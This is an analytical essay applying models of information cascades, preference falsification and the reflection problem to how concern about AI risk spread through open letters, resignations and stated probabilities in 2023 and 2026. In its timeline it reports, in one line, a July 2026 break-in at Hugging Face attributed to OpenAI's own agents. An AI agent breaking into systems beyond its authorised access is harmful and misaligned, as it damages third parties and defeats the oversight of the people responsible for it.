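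People also stay silent to protect their standing. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability. Even Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. In Kuran's model, a person choosing what to say in public weighs both the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others take it, and the discomfort of saying something she doesn't believe. When the opposition looks small, many of its sympathisers publicly support the government, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*.

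Suppose ten engineers are all privately worried about a project. One will speak regardless, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The first engineer speaks and nobody follows. Then something slight, perhaps a bad meeting, makes one of the engineers who needed two others willing to follow just one. She speaks, which is enough for the next engineer, and so on until all ten have spoken. An observer would see stated concern rise from 10% to 100%, although hardly anybody's private opinion has changed. People who most dislike speaking against their beliefs will switch first if they privately favor the winning side, or hold out longest if they favor the losing one. Kuran uses this to explain why some of the Shah's supporters stood by him even after he had fallen.

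The mechanism could hide concern about AI at a company that punishes alarm, or hide doubt at one that expects alarm. According to Neill's *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (2005), Kuran also argues in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that people answer to several audiences at once and can rarely please them all. A laboratory employee who signs a letter may gain standing among safety researchers but lose it with her product team.

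### Crowds that grow too confident

In a rational cascade, people remember that the others were following too, so their confidence stops growing. Eyster and Rabin (2010) doubt that people reason this carefully. In their model of *naive herding*, each person understands that earlier endorsers had evidence but forgets that they were also watching one another. She therefore treats a hundred endorsements as a hundred independent favourable signals. At *p* = 0.6, she would put the odds at about 400 quadrillion to 1, while a rational observer would put them at 2.25 to 1.

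The error of treating other people's estimates as independent compounds when people state exact probabilities in turn. The second person's estimate already includes the first person's signal. The third adds up both estimates, so she counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. Rational people in this setting would eventually learn the truth, because each stated probability reveals a little more information. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, people who made this error became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

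A naive group can go wrong even with a steady supply of private evidence. In another version of the model, three people take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal every time. Each would learn the truth alone, but together they can still settle on the wrong answer. Years of first-hand experience therefore don't rule this explanation out. Later work by Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) considers consumers who make the same error by assuming that each buyer of a popular product has independent reasons to like it.

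Eyster and Rabin don't present their extreme case as realistic. Most people presumably discount a crowd somewhat, but less than they should. A herd's confidence can still help show whether its members are miscounting. If a group of rational people herds on the wrong answer 40% of the time, its members' average confidence can't exceed 60%. Great certainty in a herd therefore means that its members either have much better evidence than the cascade model allows or are miscounting.

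The availability cascade, which Lichtenberg saw in the reaction to Coxon's resignation, combines several of these mechanisms. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein define it as a process in which some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and some profess it to keep others' approval. Each time someone voices the belief, the danger comes to mind more easily, and people judge dangers that come to mind easily to be more likely. A striking event usually starts the cascade, and activists may keep it going. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. One resident, Barbara Quimby, wept on television. Her fear was sincere, but it came from her neighbours and the news, as she had never tested the water herself.

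They add that one person's warning, repeated often enough, can have the effect of warnings from several people. This explanation gives more weight than any other here to how often people see a post.

Kuran and Sunstein are less clear about how firm the resulting belief is. They write that a claim seems more valid as believers accumulate, but also that the consensus is fragile because it rests on little information. These can't both be true of the same people. In their illustration, the last of five friends believes a waste dump is dangerous because all his friends do and he thinks they can't all be wrong. He is herding naively, and a small piece of contrary news wouldn't do much to change his mind.

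### The predictions side by side

If two explanations predict an observation with equal probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation gives an outsider no reason to shift toward either one. Explanations with the same letter in a column of the table make the same prediction about that column's observation, so it can't distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Timing of endorsements | Response to others' acts | Private–public gap | Small contrary shock |
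|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent evidence | Scattered, as evidence turns up | None needed (a) | None (a) | Little change (a) |
| Shared evidence | Burst after the evidence appears (a) | None needed (a) | None (a) | Little change (a), unless it discredits the source |
| Information cascade | Steady run after the first few acts (b) | Decisive early, then extra numbers add nothing | None (a) | Often breaks (b) |
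| Reputational cascade | Run after respected people commit (b) | Grows with the crowd (b) | Public concern exceeds private (b) | Little change if people fear disapproval (a); may break if they fear misjudging (b) |
| Unravelling of hidden concern | Long silence, then a burst (a) | Grows with the crowd (b) | Private concern exceeds public until the burst | Little change (a) |
| Availability cascade | Burst after a striking event (a), then a run (b) | Grows with the crowd and with repetition (b) | Public concern exceeds private for some (b) | Breaks for some (b), little change for others (a) |
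| Naive herding | Steady run after the first few acts (b) | Grows with the crowd (b) | None (a) | Little change (a) |

**Timing** is the easiest thing to observe but the least useful for separating the explanations. People who gather evidence separately finish at different times, so convergent evidence should produce scattered endorsements, though a new test that many laboratories adopt at once would bring them closer together. Shared evidence reaches everyone at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein say that if everyone responded to news in the same way, the result would be "a sudden collective shift by independent actors", while a cascade spreads in stages because some people need more persuading. But people also read at different speeds, which would stagger their responses to the same report. An unravelling can look identical to a response to shared evidence if a public incident makes it safe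 to speak, and an availability cascade normally starts with an incident too. Afterwards, responses to evidence should peak early and tail off, while an availability cascade should speed up as coverage grows.

Information cascades and naive herding both start when a few people act on their own signals and a series of others follow them. In a reputational cascade, people also wait for someone they can safely side with. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015), finance researchers long treated clustered trades as proof of herding, although a public announcement can produce the same clustering.

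**Response to others' endorsements** is more revealing, provided the evidence stays fixed while the number of endorsers changes. People with convergent or shared evidence would have endorsed the claim without knowing what anyone else thought. In an information cascade, the first two endorsements are enough to make everyone after them endorse the claim, and the hundredth person is no more persuaded than the third, whereas naive herders grow more certain with each endorsement.

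Social pressure also increases with the crowd, but it often depends on proportions, as in Neill's model. Someone who wants to fit in feels about the same pressure from 60 colleagues out of 100 as from 600 out of 1,000, and a person with strong enough views may hold out indefinitely. A naive herder would find the larger group far more convincing, because its majority leads by 200 people instead of 20. Anonymity also separates the two, because it removes most of the pressure in a reputational cascade or an unravelling but doesn't change a naive herder's reasoning. An availability cascade should respond to both numbers and anonymity. It should also respond to how often people hear the claim, even if nobody new has endorsed it.

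A secret ballot would expose the **private–public gap**. Kuran and Sunstein imagine officials who publicly back a plan to relocate residents but privately think it ludicrous. So in a reputational cascade, public concern exceeds private concern. Before an unravelling, private concern exceeds public concern, and the gap closes when people start to speak. If both are happening in different parts of a company, the two gaps can cancel out, and a survey that reports only averages could show no gap. In an availability cascade, some people are pretending and others are persuaded, so the gap should be smaller than in a purely reputational cascade.

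The other four explanations predict no gap between what people say and what they believe. People most often get this prediction wrong for information cascades. Carol believes what she says, because she copied others before she formed her all-things-considered belief. A secret ballot would therefore return the same answer as a show of hands. To detect the copying, one would have to ask for her independent impression. If the claim is true and *p* is 0.6, about 40% of the people in the cascade would report that their own evidence pointed the other way. Naive herders would show a similar split, but their confidence would exceed what their own evidence supports by much more. Under convergent or shared evidence, independent impressions should mostly match public statements.

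A small contrary shock distinguishes an information cascade from most other explanations of agreement, since one weak signal has about a 24% chance of reversing a cascade. A consensus based on convergent evidence barely moves, because so much other evidence supports it. If people were already privately concerned before an unravelling, a minor fact leaves their original reasons in place and gives them no reason to hide their concern again. A naive herd is just as steady, but for a bad reason. Someone who wrongly thinks she has seen a hundred favourable signals will want a hundred contrary ones before she reaches even odds. Resistance to shocks therefore can't show by itself that a consensus is well founded.

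A reputational cascade may or may not break when contrary evidence appears. People who conform to avoid their colleagues' disapproval will still have that reason to conform, because the evidence doesn't reduce the disapproval. But the manager who invested at 55% was afraid of looking like a poor judge, and one contrary public signal as good as her own would lower the probability to about 40% and change her mind. An availability cascade includes both kinds of people, so contrary evidence should lead some to change their position but not others.

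If people agree because they relied on the same evidence, the effect of a contrary finding should depend more on what it challenges than on its size. A contrary result from another line of research should have little effect if the shared source is strong. But if someone finds an error in that source, everyone who relied on it has reason to reconsider at the same time.

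## Whether the conditions for a cascade hold

These predictions are worth testing only on acts that could be part of a cascade. When Bikhchandani and colleagues chose real examples for their 1992 paper, they looked for four conditions: people act in sequence, they combine their private signals with what they learn from those who acted earlier, they see others' acts instead of hearing their reasons, and no sanctions or practical gains push everyone towards the same act.

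They applied the list loosely. They required only a rough order of acting, and people didn't need to know the whole history if they knew how many had endorsed and how many had declined. They also worried less about conversation than about the other conditions, because they thought people's actions were more convincing than their words. Later theorists worked out what happens when the conditions fail, and the answer depends on whether the act is a signature, a stated probability, a published argument or a resignation.

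### Acting in sequence and seeing who acted

If organisers collect signatures privately and publish them together, signers can't see a list of who else has signed, though colleagues may still tell each other. Once the list is public and open to new names, anyone deciding whether to sign can see who already has. The same letter can therefore have independent signatures from before publication and copied ones from afterwards.

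In the basic model people act in a fixed order, but a signer can choose when to sign. Waiting lets her learn from others, and people with good information gain least from it. In Zhang's model, as described in a later review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, then everyone else follows at once. The group's agreement rests on that one person's signal, so signatures that arrive nearly together can still result from copying.

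A letter also shows only who signed, not who declined. The review covers a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only the number of endorsements and don't know their own place in the queue. In a large population, a run of endorsements almost certainly starts, whether or not the claim is true. A run of refusals can't start. If seeing no endorsements were enough to make people refuse, the first person would refuse and so would everyone else, whatever their signals, so the lack of endorsements would carry no information about the claim.

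People who know roughly when they arrived can better estimate how many others have already declined. An employee who finds twelve names on a letter that has circulated in a large company for a week can guess that many colleagues saw it and chose not to sign. An outsider needs a similar estimate to interpret the 1,171 names on the July letter.

Most people see only some of the decisions made before their own. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) models this case. If there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, the group eventually learns the truth, provided that later people keep seeing more recent decisions and not just those of the same few early people. AI researchers would fail to meet this condition if they all followed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton and ignored what anyone had concluded since.

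When private signals have limited strength, groups in most networks do not reach the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues found some random networks in which they do, but a group cannot if everyone sees every earlier action. Seeing less can help because a person who sees nobody else's action has to use her own signal. An engineer whose team never discusses extinction may therefore add more evidence by signing a letter than a safety researcher whose whole team has signed.

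A cascade can form even when people see only a random sample of the crowd. Suppose each person sees one randomly chosen predecessor. Once a typical predecessor is more reliable than a single private signal, everyone copies the person they saw, and the group stops learning. Their choices can still differ, because they copied different people. The public disagreement between LeCun and Hinton therefore doesn't show that the researchers on either side reached their views independently.

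### Signatures, probabilities and arguments

Someone who can only sign or not sign has just two ways to express everything she knows. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, studied people who can choose any point on a scale and want to be as close to the truth as possible. Their choices reveal their beliefs exactly, so no one's private signal is lost.

Suppose the four people in the basic model receive favourable, favourable, unfavourable and unfavourable signals, in that order, each with a precision of 0.6. If they can only sign or decline, all four sign. If they state probabilities instead, Ann says 60%, Bob 69%, Carol 60% and Dan 50%. Dan can then see Carol's doubts, and a fifth person learns that the evidence is evenly balanced.

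Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, shows that what matters is whether every change of belief changes the act, so not every numerical scale would do. He calls a decision with this property *responsive*. Write *a*\*(*μ*) for the best act of a person who gives the claim a probability *μ*. The decision is responsive if *a*\*(*μ*) and *a*\*(*ν*) differ whenever *μ* and *ν* differ. Suppose people lose the square of the distance between the number they state and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The best number to state is then the belief itself, so *a*\*(*μ*) = *μ* and the decision is responsive. In a responsive decision, the group always learns the truth in the end, even from weak signals.

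Ali's counterexample is a scale that excludes the lowest values. If nobody may state a figure below 5%, a person who believes 4% and one who believes 0.1% both say 5%. The scale still offers infinitely many numbers, but a group near the bottom can get stuck at 5%.

Stated probabilities of catastrophe have a similar defect, because people like round numbers. If everyone rounds to the nearest 10%, starts at even odds, and gets signals that are right 60% of the time, rounding does little harm at first. A cascade can't start until favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by six, when the odds are about 11 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for signatures. But if everyone starts at 10%, a favourable signal raises their estimate to 14% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 7%. Both round to 10%, so everyone says "10%" from the first person onward and no one learns anything from anyone else.

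Hubinger's "above 10%" is coarser still, because his estimate could rise from 15% to 40% and the statement would still hold. For this purpose, it works like a signature, except that readers know the threshold.

A reader can infer a speaker's private signal from an exact figure only by subtracting what the speaker learned from other people. Readers in Lee's model can do this because they saw the same earlier acts as the speaker. Someone reading another person's p(doom) usually doesn't know whose opinions have gone into it. The naive herders in Eyster and Rabin's model don't do the subtraction, so they go wrong even with exact figures.

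Publishing an argument is a more direct way to share a signal. A reader who can check the argument no longer has to guess what the author knew, and she can reject the conclusion if she finds a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues accept in their 1992 paper that conversation leads people towards the right answer if it is credible and takes no effort.

Listeners learn from what someone says about AI risk only if they can judge it or have some other reason to trust the speaker. Someone who cannot follow a technical paper on how a model conceals its reasoning learns mainly that its author is worried, which she could have learned from the author's signature on an open letter. Even experts are in this position when a laboratory employee says that something confidential alarmed her, because they cannot examine it.

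According to the later review, people also often fail to pass on all their reasons, especially those they got from someone else. Hearing part of a predecessor's evidence is like having a somewhat better private signal, which makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't prevent them. Wrong cascades can still arise if asking for the reasons takes even a little effort, because when the crowd already seems reliable, a busy person will copy a colleague's conclusion rather than spend an afternoon finding out how he reached it.

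### Strong evidence and the informed dissenter

In the basic model, nobody can know much more than anybody else. If each person's signal has a precision of 0.6, the next person's signal cannot outweigh earlier choices that favor one option by odds of more than 1.5 to 1. Economists call signals of limited strength *bounded*. Signals are *unbounded* if there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd's.

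Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a crowd can settle on the wrong answer for good only if signals are bounded. To see why, suppose that a crowd with unbounded signals got stuck at odds of 20 to 1 in favor of its answer. Each newcomer might hold evidence strong enough to make her disagree, and she is more likely to hold it if the crowd is wrong, so her agreement is slight evidence that the crowd is right. An endless series of newcomers would keep adding evidence, so the odds could not stay at 20 to 1.

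A refusal is far more informative than an endorsement. Someone who refuses when the odds are 20 to 1 in favour must have evidence of at least 20 to 1 against. Anyone who understands this should lower their odds to even or below, no matter how many people endorsed earlier.

A few people who know much more than the rest are enough to produce this effect, even if signals are bounded. Suppose that in the basic cascade, from the third person onward, one in a hundred has seen an unreleased model and holds a signal that is right 95% of the time. Nobody else can tell who these people are, but they would refuse if their evidence pointed that way, so an unbroken run of endorsements gradually becomes more convincing. After a hundred endorsements, the odds in favor of the claim are about 5.5 to 1 instead of 2.25 to 1. If the 101st person then refuses, she must be informed, so the odds become about 3.5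 to 1 against the claim, and the next uninformed person refuses whatever her own signal is.

The review also describes Callander and Hörner's result that people who see only the totals for each side may sometimes do best to join the minority. Early choices tend to attract followers, so a small minority may consist of well-informed people who arrived late and broke away.

This depends on why people think the dissenter dissented. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was well known before he declined to sign the October letter. If people would have expected him to refuse whatever evidence he had seen, they can't infer anything about that evidence from his refusal, though they might from his reasons. Hinton was also a dissenter in a sense, because most eminent researchers had not publicly endorsed the concern when he left Google in May 2023. If some people signed the Center for AI Safety's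 statement that month because they inferred that he must have strong evidence, their signatures add little evidence beyond his departure.

Strong evidence may also be easier to get for AI risk than against it. Ali notes that to escape a wrong herd, people need signals of unlimited strength in favour of the truth they are missing, and that equally strong signals for the other side don't help. An employee could conceivably watch a model do something that leaves her in little doubt about the danger, but it is hard to think of a single observation that would be equally good evidence that no future system will cause extinction. So a mistaken consensus of unconcern should be easier to break than a mistaken consensus of concern.

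Unbounded signals lead to the truth eventually, but if strong evidence is rare enough, the expected wait is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no data could distinguish a world in which extremely strong signals are extremely rare from one in which they don't exist.

They also show that when signals are bounded and people start from even odds and choose between two acts, the crowd's acts never reveal more than two of the strongest possible signals would. That limit is 2.25 to 1 at a precision of 0.6 and 361 to 1 at 0.95, so a cascade among very well-informed people can be strong evidence.

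### Pressure and differing aims

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that pressure to conform doesn't rule out a cascade. People who benefit from doing what others do still have to settle on one action, and the first few signals may determine which one.

Ali and Kartik (2012), in *Herding with collective preferences*, show that herds can also form among people who care what others do as well as what others know. Their applications include elections in which people vote in turn and contributions to a public good. An open letter is similar to both in that a thousand signatures may achieve far more than one. John Schulman signed the July letter to help establish common knowledge, so he had a reason to care how many others would sign. An early signer with that aim may sign partly to encourage others, which makes her signature a poorer guide to her own evidence.

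Resigning is different because the practical incentives discourage it. Anyone who resigns loses a salary, and the tenth person to leave will probably get less attention than the first. If many people resigned anyway, an outsider would have more reason to think they were learning from each other.

What engineers give up by resigning also makes a run of resignations hard to start. Suppose they would resign only if they thought the claim at least 90% likely. If each starts at even odds and has one piece of private evidence that is right 60% of the time, none can be more than 60% confident. Nobody resigns whatever their evidence shows, so their colleagues learn nothing from the lack of resignations. Someone who does resign must have much stronger evidence, or less to lose. If her colleagues had the same threshold and believed she had evidence they lacked, they should all resign too. Hubinger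 publicly backed Coxon but did not announce his own resignation, so agreeing with someone who resigns is evidently not enough to make a colleague do the same.

People may even respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. One worried employee signs a letter about pacing, while another becomes less willing to sign as she grows more worried, because she thinks a slowdown would help a more reckless competitor. If enough people are like her, the share who sign could be the same whether the claim is true or false. Smith and Sørensen (2000) show that a crowd can reach such a point and stay there, with each type of person permanently split between the two acts. This is not a cascade, because people are still using their own evidence, but as in a cascade, neither they nor an outsider can learn from the acts.

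### Who has private information

A cascade does the most damage where people have good private signals, because those signals go unused. Laboratory staff can discuss what they have seen of unreleased systems with colleagues, but confidentiality often means they know little about the views of staff at other companies beyond who has signed public statements. A cascade therefore seems more likely to spread from one laboratory to another than among colleagues who work on the same model.

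A laboratory employee's private signal about whether a superintelligence would kill people is mostly her own judgement of the reasoning, and an academic machine-learning researcher may judge it equally well. Academics have more reason to defer to laboratory staff about capabilities.

Executives' statements are furthest from meeting the condition about pressure, because investors and regulators are listening. Trained forecasters best meet the conditions for escaping a cascade because they state probabilities, although most have no inside knowledge of the laboratories to contribute.

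Most members of the public have never seen an unreleased model. They could study the arguments, but that takes time, and the review shows how even a small effort can stop people from gathering evidence. In the basic model, if getting a private signal takes any effort, only the first person gets one, because everyone after her would do just as well by copying. A hundred endorsements would then provide only as much evidence as the first person's signal, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1.

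Noise makes this worse. Suppose people hear about the first person's choice through a news report that gets it wrong one time in twenty. If she is right 60% of the time, those who follow the report are right 59% of the time. They would do better by looking into the matter themselves, but few would bother for one percentage point. News reports have made this kind of error, turning the July signers' request for tools into a call for a slowdown. Public agreement is weak evidence about extinction even if nobody is in a cascade, because most people had so little private information to begin with.

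Some people overrate their own judgement, and this lets others learn more from their choices. In one of the review's examples, the first ten people all greatly overestimate how good their signals are. Each follows their own signal, so later people have ten signals to learn from instead of two. A field is less likely to fall into a cascade if it has many stubborn people who think poorly of each other's reasoning, and AI research has some on both sides of the debate about risk.

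The table applies the four conditions to each act. "Excluded" means that, under the theory, a lasting cascade cannot occur if people behave as the row describes.

| Act | In sequence, with earlier acts visible? | Private information? | Does the act hide the evidence? | Pressure to conform? | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing before anyone can see or hear who else has signed | No | Varies | Yes | Little | Excluded |
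| Signing an open list | Yes, but refusals are invisible | Varies | Yes | Often | Possible |
| Stating an exact, honest probability that readers can interpret | Often | Varies | No | Some | Excluded |
| Stating a round number or a threshold | Often | Varies | Partly | Some | Possible |
| Publishing an argument, for readers who can check it | Yes | Usually | Only what the author leaves out | Some | Unlikely |
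| Publishing an argument, for other readers | Yes | Usually | Yes, in effect | Some | Possible |
| Resigning | Yes | Probably strong | Yes, unless the person explains | Mostly against | Unlikely |

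## What the timing of endorsements shows

Most endorsements that could belong to a cascade came in two bursts, one in the spring of 2023 and one between July and September 2026. In either burst, people may have been responding independently to the same public evidence. Dates alone can't settle this, because an observer would also need to know what each person would have done with the same evidence but without seeing anyone else's endorsement.

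### The reflection problem

People in a group may behave alike because they influence each other or because they face the same circumstances. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the difficulty of telling these apart the *reflection problem*. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

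A small example shows how complete the confusion can be. Suppose laboratory researchers become more likely to sign a warning as they see stronger evidence and as more of their colleagues sign. In the simplest model from Manski (1991), a working paper of the same title,

share who sign = *β* × (share of colleagues who sign) + *γ* × (strength of evidence).

Here *β* measures how much people follow each other, and *γ* measures how much they follow the evidence. If everyone in the laboratory sees the same evidence, the share who sign settles at *γ* × evidence / (1 − *β*). If an incident then raises the strength of the evidence from 1 to 3, and the share who sign rises from 20% to 60%, at least three explanations fit the change.

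| How much people follow each other | *β* | *γ* (percentage points) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 20 | 20% | 60% |
| A fair amount | 0.5 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Almost entirely | 0.9 | 2 | 20% | 60% |

All 60 points come directly from the evidence in the first case, but only six do in the last, with the other 54 coming from colleagues. Even *β* = 1 with *γ* = 0 fits, because the equation then reduces to the share equaling itself. Manski worries that a careless researcher could get this result and conclude that people mirror their group.

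Daily figures can look the same with or without copying. If people respond to how many colleagues had signed the day before, and *β* is 0.5, the share climbs from 20% to 40%, then 50%, then 55%. If nobody copies and everyone reads the incident report at once, the share jumps straight to 60%. But if half of those who haven't read the report do so each day, the share follows the same gradual path with no copying at all. Manski warns against thinking that data over time "solve" the problem, because a researcher has to assume how quickly influence travels and usually has no evidence for the assumption.

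An analyst can distinguish the two effects only if people in the same group have seen different evidence. Suppose two researchers have each seen evidence of strength 2. One works in a group where the average is 3 and 60% sign, and the other in a group where the average is 1 and 20% sign. If colleagues don't influence each other, each researcher has a 40% chance of signing. If *β* is 0.5, the chances are 50% and 30%. A gap like this would show that colleagues influence who signs, provided the analyst knew whose behaviour each person watches. An engineer might compare herself with her team, with safety researchers at other companies, or with strangers on X.

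The gap still wouldn't show *how* colleagues matter. The first researcher might have signed because many of her colleagues had, or because they had shared evidence that convinced her, and both can produce identical numbers. Manski concludes that behaviour alone is too weak a guide, and that we also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

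Copying can also produce a burst of endorsements if people hold back until someone else has spoken. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied firms that spot an opportunity during a recession. The opportunity is a sign of recovery, but each firm would prefer to see whether others invest first, and if they all wait, they learn nothing from each other.

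Suppose two engineers each get a private signal about whether a warning is true, and each signal is right 60% of the time. An engineer is worried if her signal suggests the warning is true. If she speaks, she gains 1 if the warning is true and loses 1.2 if it is false, so a worried engineer who speaks at once has an expected gain of 0.12. If she could count on the other engineer to speak at once whenever he was worried, she would do better to wait a day and speak only if he had, which would raise her expected gain to 0.168. But he has the same reason to wait, so neither can count on the other to speak first.

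If a day's delay reduces the gain by 5%, the incentives to speak and to wait balance when each worried engineer has about a 75% chance of speaking on the first day. If neither speaks that day, each takes it as a sign that the other isn't worried, and both stay silent for good. When both are worried, this happens about 6% of the time.

In large groups, Chamley and Gale find a quiet period followed by a surge or a collapse. Adding people only increases the number who wait. According to *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, a set of lecture notes on the model, once a noticeable fraction of a large group has acted, the rest can infer almost everything the group knows. If people also lose very little by waiting, they may fail to make a good investment but almost never rush into a bad one, so a surge of this kind would be excellent evidence that the investment is good.

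*Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997) describes a rush to invest that would be poor evidence, because it reflects only the best-informed person's signal. Better-informed people stop waiting sooner, so the rest can identify her and copy her. *Strategic delay and information cascades* (Cartwright, 2015) corrected the result: people still delay, but a cascade follows only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme.

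In both models, an outside observer sees silence and then a crowd. The crowd's agreement may be nearly conclusive evidence in one model, but in the other it is worth only as much as the first member's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a third model, by Caplin and Leahy, in which firms privately gather information through an uneventful period and then abandon a project at about the same time, a decision that turns out to be right.

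The same review does find that bursts favour cascades over one rival explanation. In a model by Gul and Lundholm, people choose both when to act and exactly how much to do, so their acts reveal what they know and no cascade can form. Two people will act close together, but in a larger group only the last two do. Copying therefore explains a burst better than this kind of learning does, unless news has arrived that could explain the burst by itself.

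### Separating evidence from endorsement

An analyst can list evidence events, such as model releases, incidents and test results, separately from endorsements, and count the new endorsers after each. An increase that follows other endorsements, with no new evidence, more likely reflects copying, but an increase that follows new evidence could come from either copying or independent judgment.

The next step is to look up what each endorser said before. Someone who gave the same odds a year ago can't have got her view from the latest burst of endorsements, and she should count once, however often she repeats it. If an endorser's view has changed, she is a new believer, and her reasons for changing it are worth reading.

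The table applies the first part of this to both bursts. It counts days from the most recent listed event and restarts the count for each burst.

| Date | Event | Kind | Days since evidence | Days since an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Evidence | | |
| 22 March | Pause letter | Endorsement | 8 | None earlier |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | Endorsement | 48 | 40 |
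| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk | Endorsement | 77 | 29 |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Evidence | | |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI says its own models did it | Evidence | | |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Endorsement | 8 or fewer | None earlier |
| 26 August | METR reports on the break-in | Evidence | | |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Evidence | | |
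| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger backs him | Endorsement | 5 | 42 |
| 9 September | Christiano's statement | Endorsement | 6 | 1 |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Endorsement | 9 | 3 or fewer |

### Spring 2023

The pause letter appeared eight days after GPT-4's release and called for a pause on training more powerful systems, so its organisers were responding to public evidence. It is harder to tell what prompted the later endorsements. People kept discovering new GPT-4 capabilities for weeks, so Hinton could have been responding to the model, to the letter, or to systems he had seen inside Google.

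He told the New York Times as he left that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. That makes him a new believer, at least about timing. Bengio signed both the letter in March and the statement in May. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a talk in which he described a similar change, saying that researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries and that it might now take a few years.

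Bengio and Hinton both changed their minds about how soon advanced AI could arrive, and both cite the speed of progress. Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter more than a month before Hinton spoke out, so Hinton could have been following Bengio's public act, but not the reverse. They are also old collaborators, and we can't tell from the dates of their public acts what they told each other privately.

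This test does not work for most of the hundreds of scientists who joined them on the May statement. Their names came out on the same day, a month after Hinton's departure and eleven weeks after GPT-4, so the list does not show the order in which they decided to sign. Most had also never given a dated estimate to compare with their signature.

### July to September 2026

The July letter looks like a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack, described in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Eight days later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the letter's warning.

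Open letters collect signatures before they are published. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, mention that Bloomberg had already reported the petition circulating among employees, and that Anthropic had said in June that an option to slow or pause would be good for the world. *Pacing the Frontier* is about automated AI research and never mentions a break-in, which would be odd if the break-in had prompted it. Some people may have signed before they knew about the Hugging Face break-in and others because of it, but the published list doesn't distinguish between them.

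The counts around the launch are a little more useful. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of 1,134 signers late on launch day, and thezvi reported 1,224 a day later. The 90 new names are about 7% of the larger total. Even if all 90 people signed because of the names already published, at least nine in ten signers had committed by the end of the first day, most of them presumably before the public could see any names. Any copying among these earlier signers happened in offices and private messages, where it left no dates.

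September is easier to examine because there were few speakers and several had already given their odds. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September. Coxon resigned five days later, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) dates both researchers' statements to Tuesday the 8th, but Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* dates Coxon's post to Wednesday.

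Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, came next. OpenAI had just appointed him to the board of its foundation. He wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Hinton told the BBC that week that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". On Saturday the 12th Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with it and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. Three days later he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed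 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

That is a lot of endorsement for one week. Here is how it compares with what the same people had said or done earlier.

| Speaker | Earlier position | September 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% to 20%, on 12 August 2026 | 10% within a decade is reasonable | Nothing visible |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe; signed the July letter | Calls for slower development | His policy, not evidently his odds |
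| Musk | About 20% | Agrees with Amodei | Nothing visible in his odds |
| Altman | Signed the 2023 statement; wanted an international watchdog by July 2026 | Agrees with Amodei | His policy |
| Christiano | 22% chance of an AI takeover, in April 2023 | Meaningful risk in the very near term | His timing |
| Hubinger | Already worked on preventing such outcomes | Above 10% within a decade | Perhaps his timing |
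| Coxon | Three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies are gambling with everyone's lives | Unknown |

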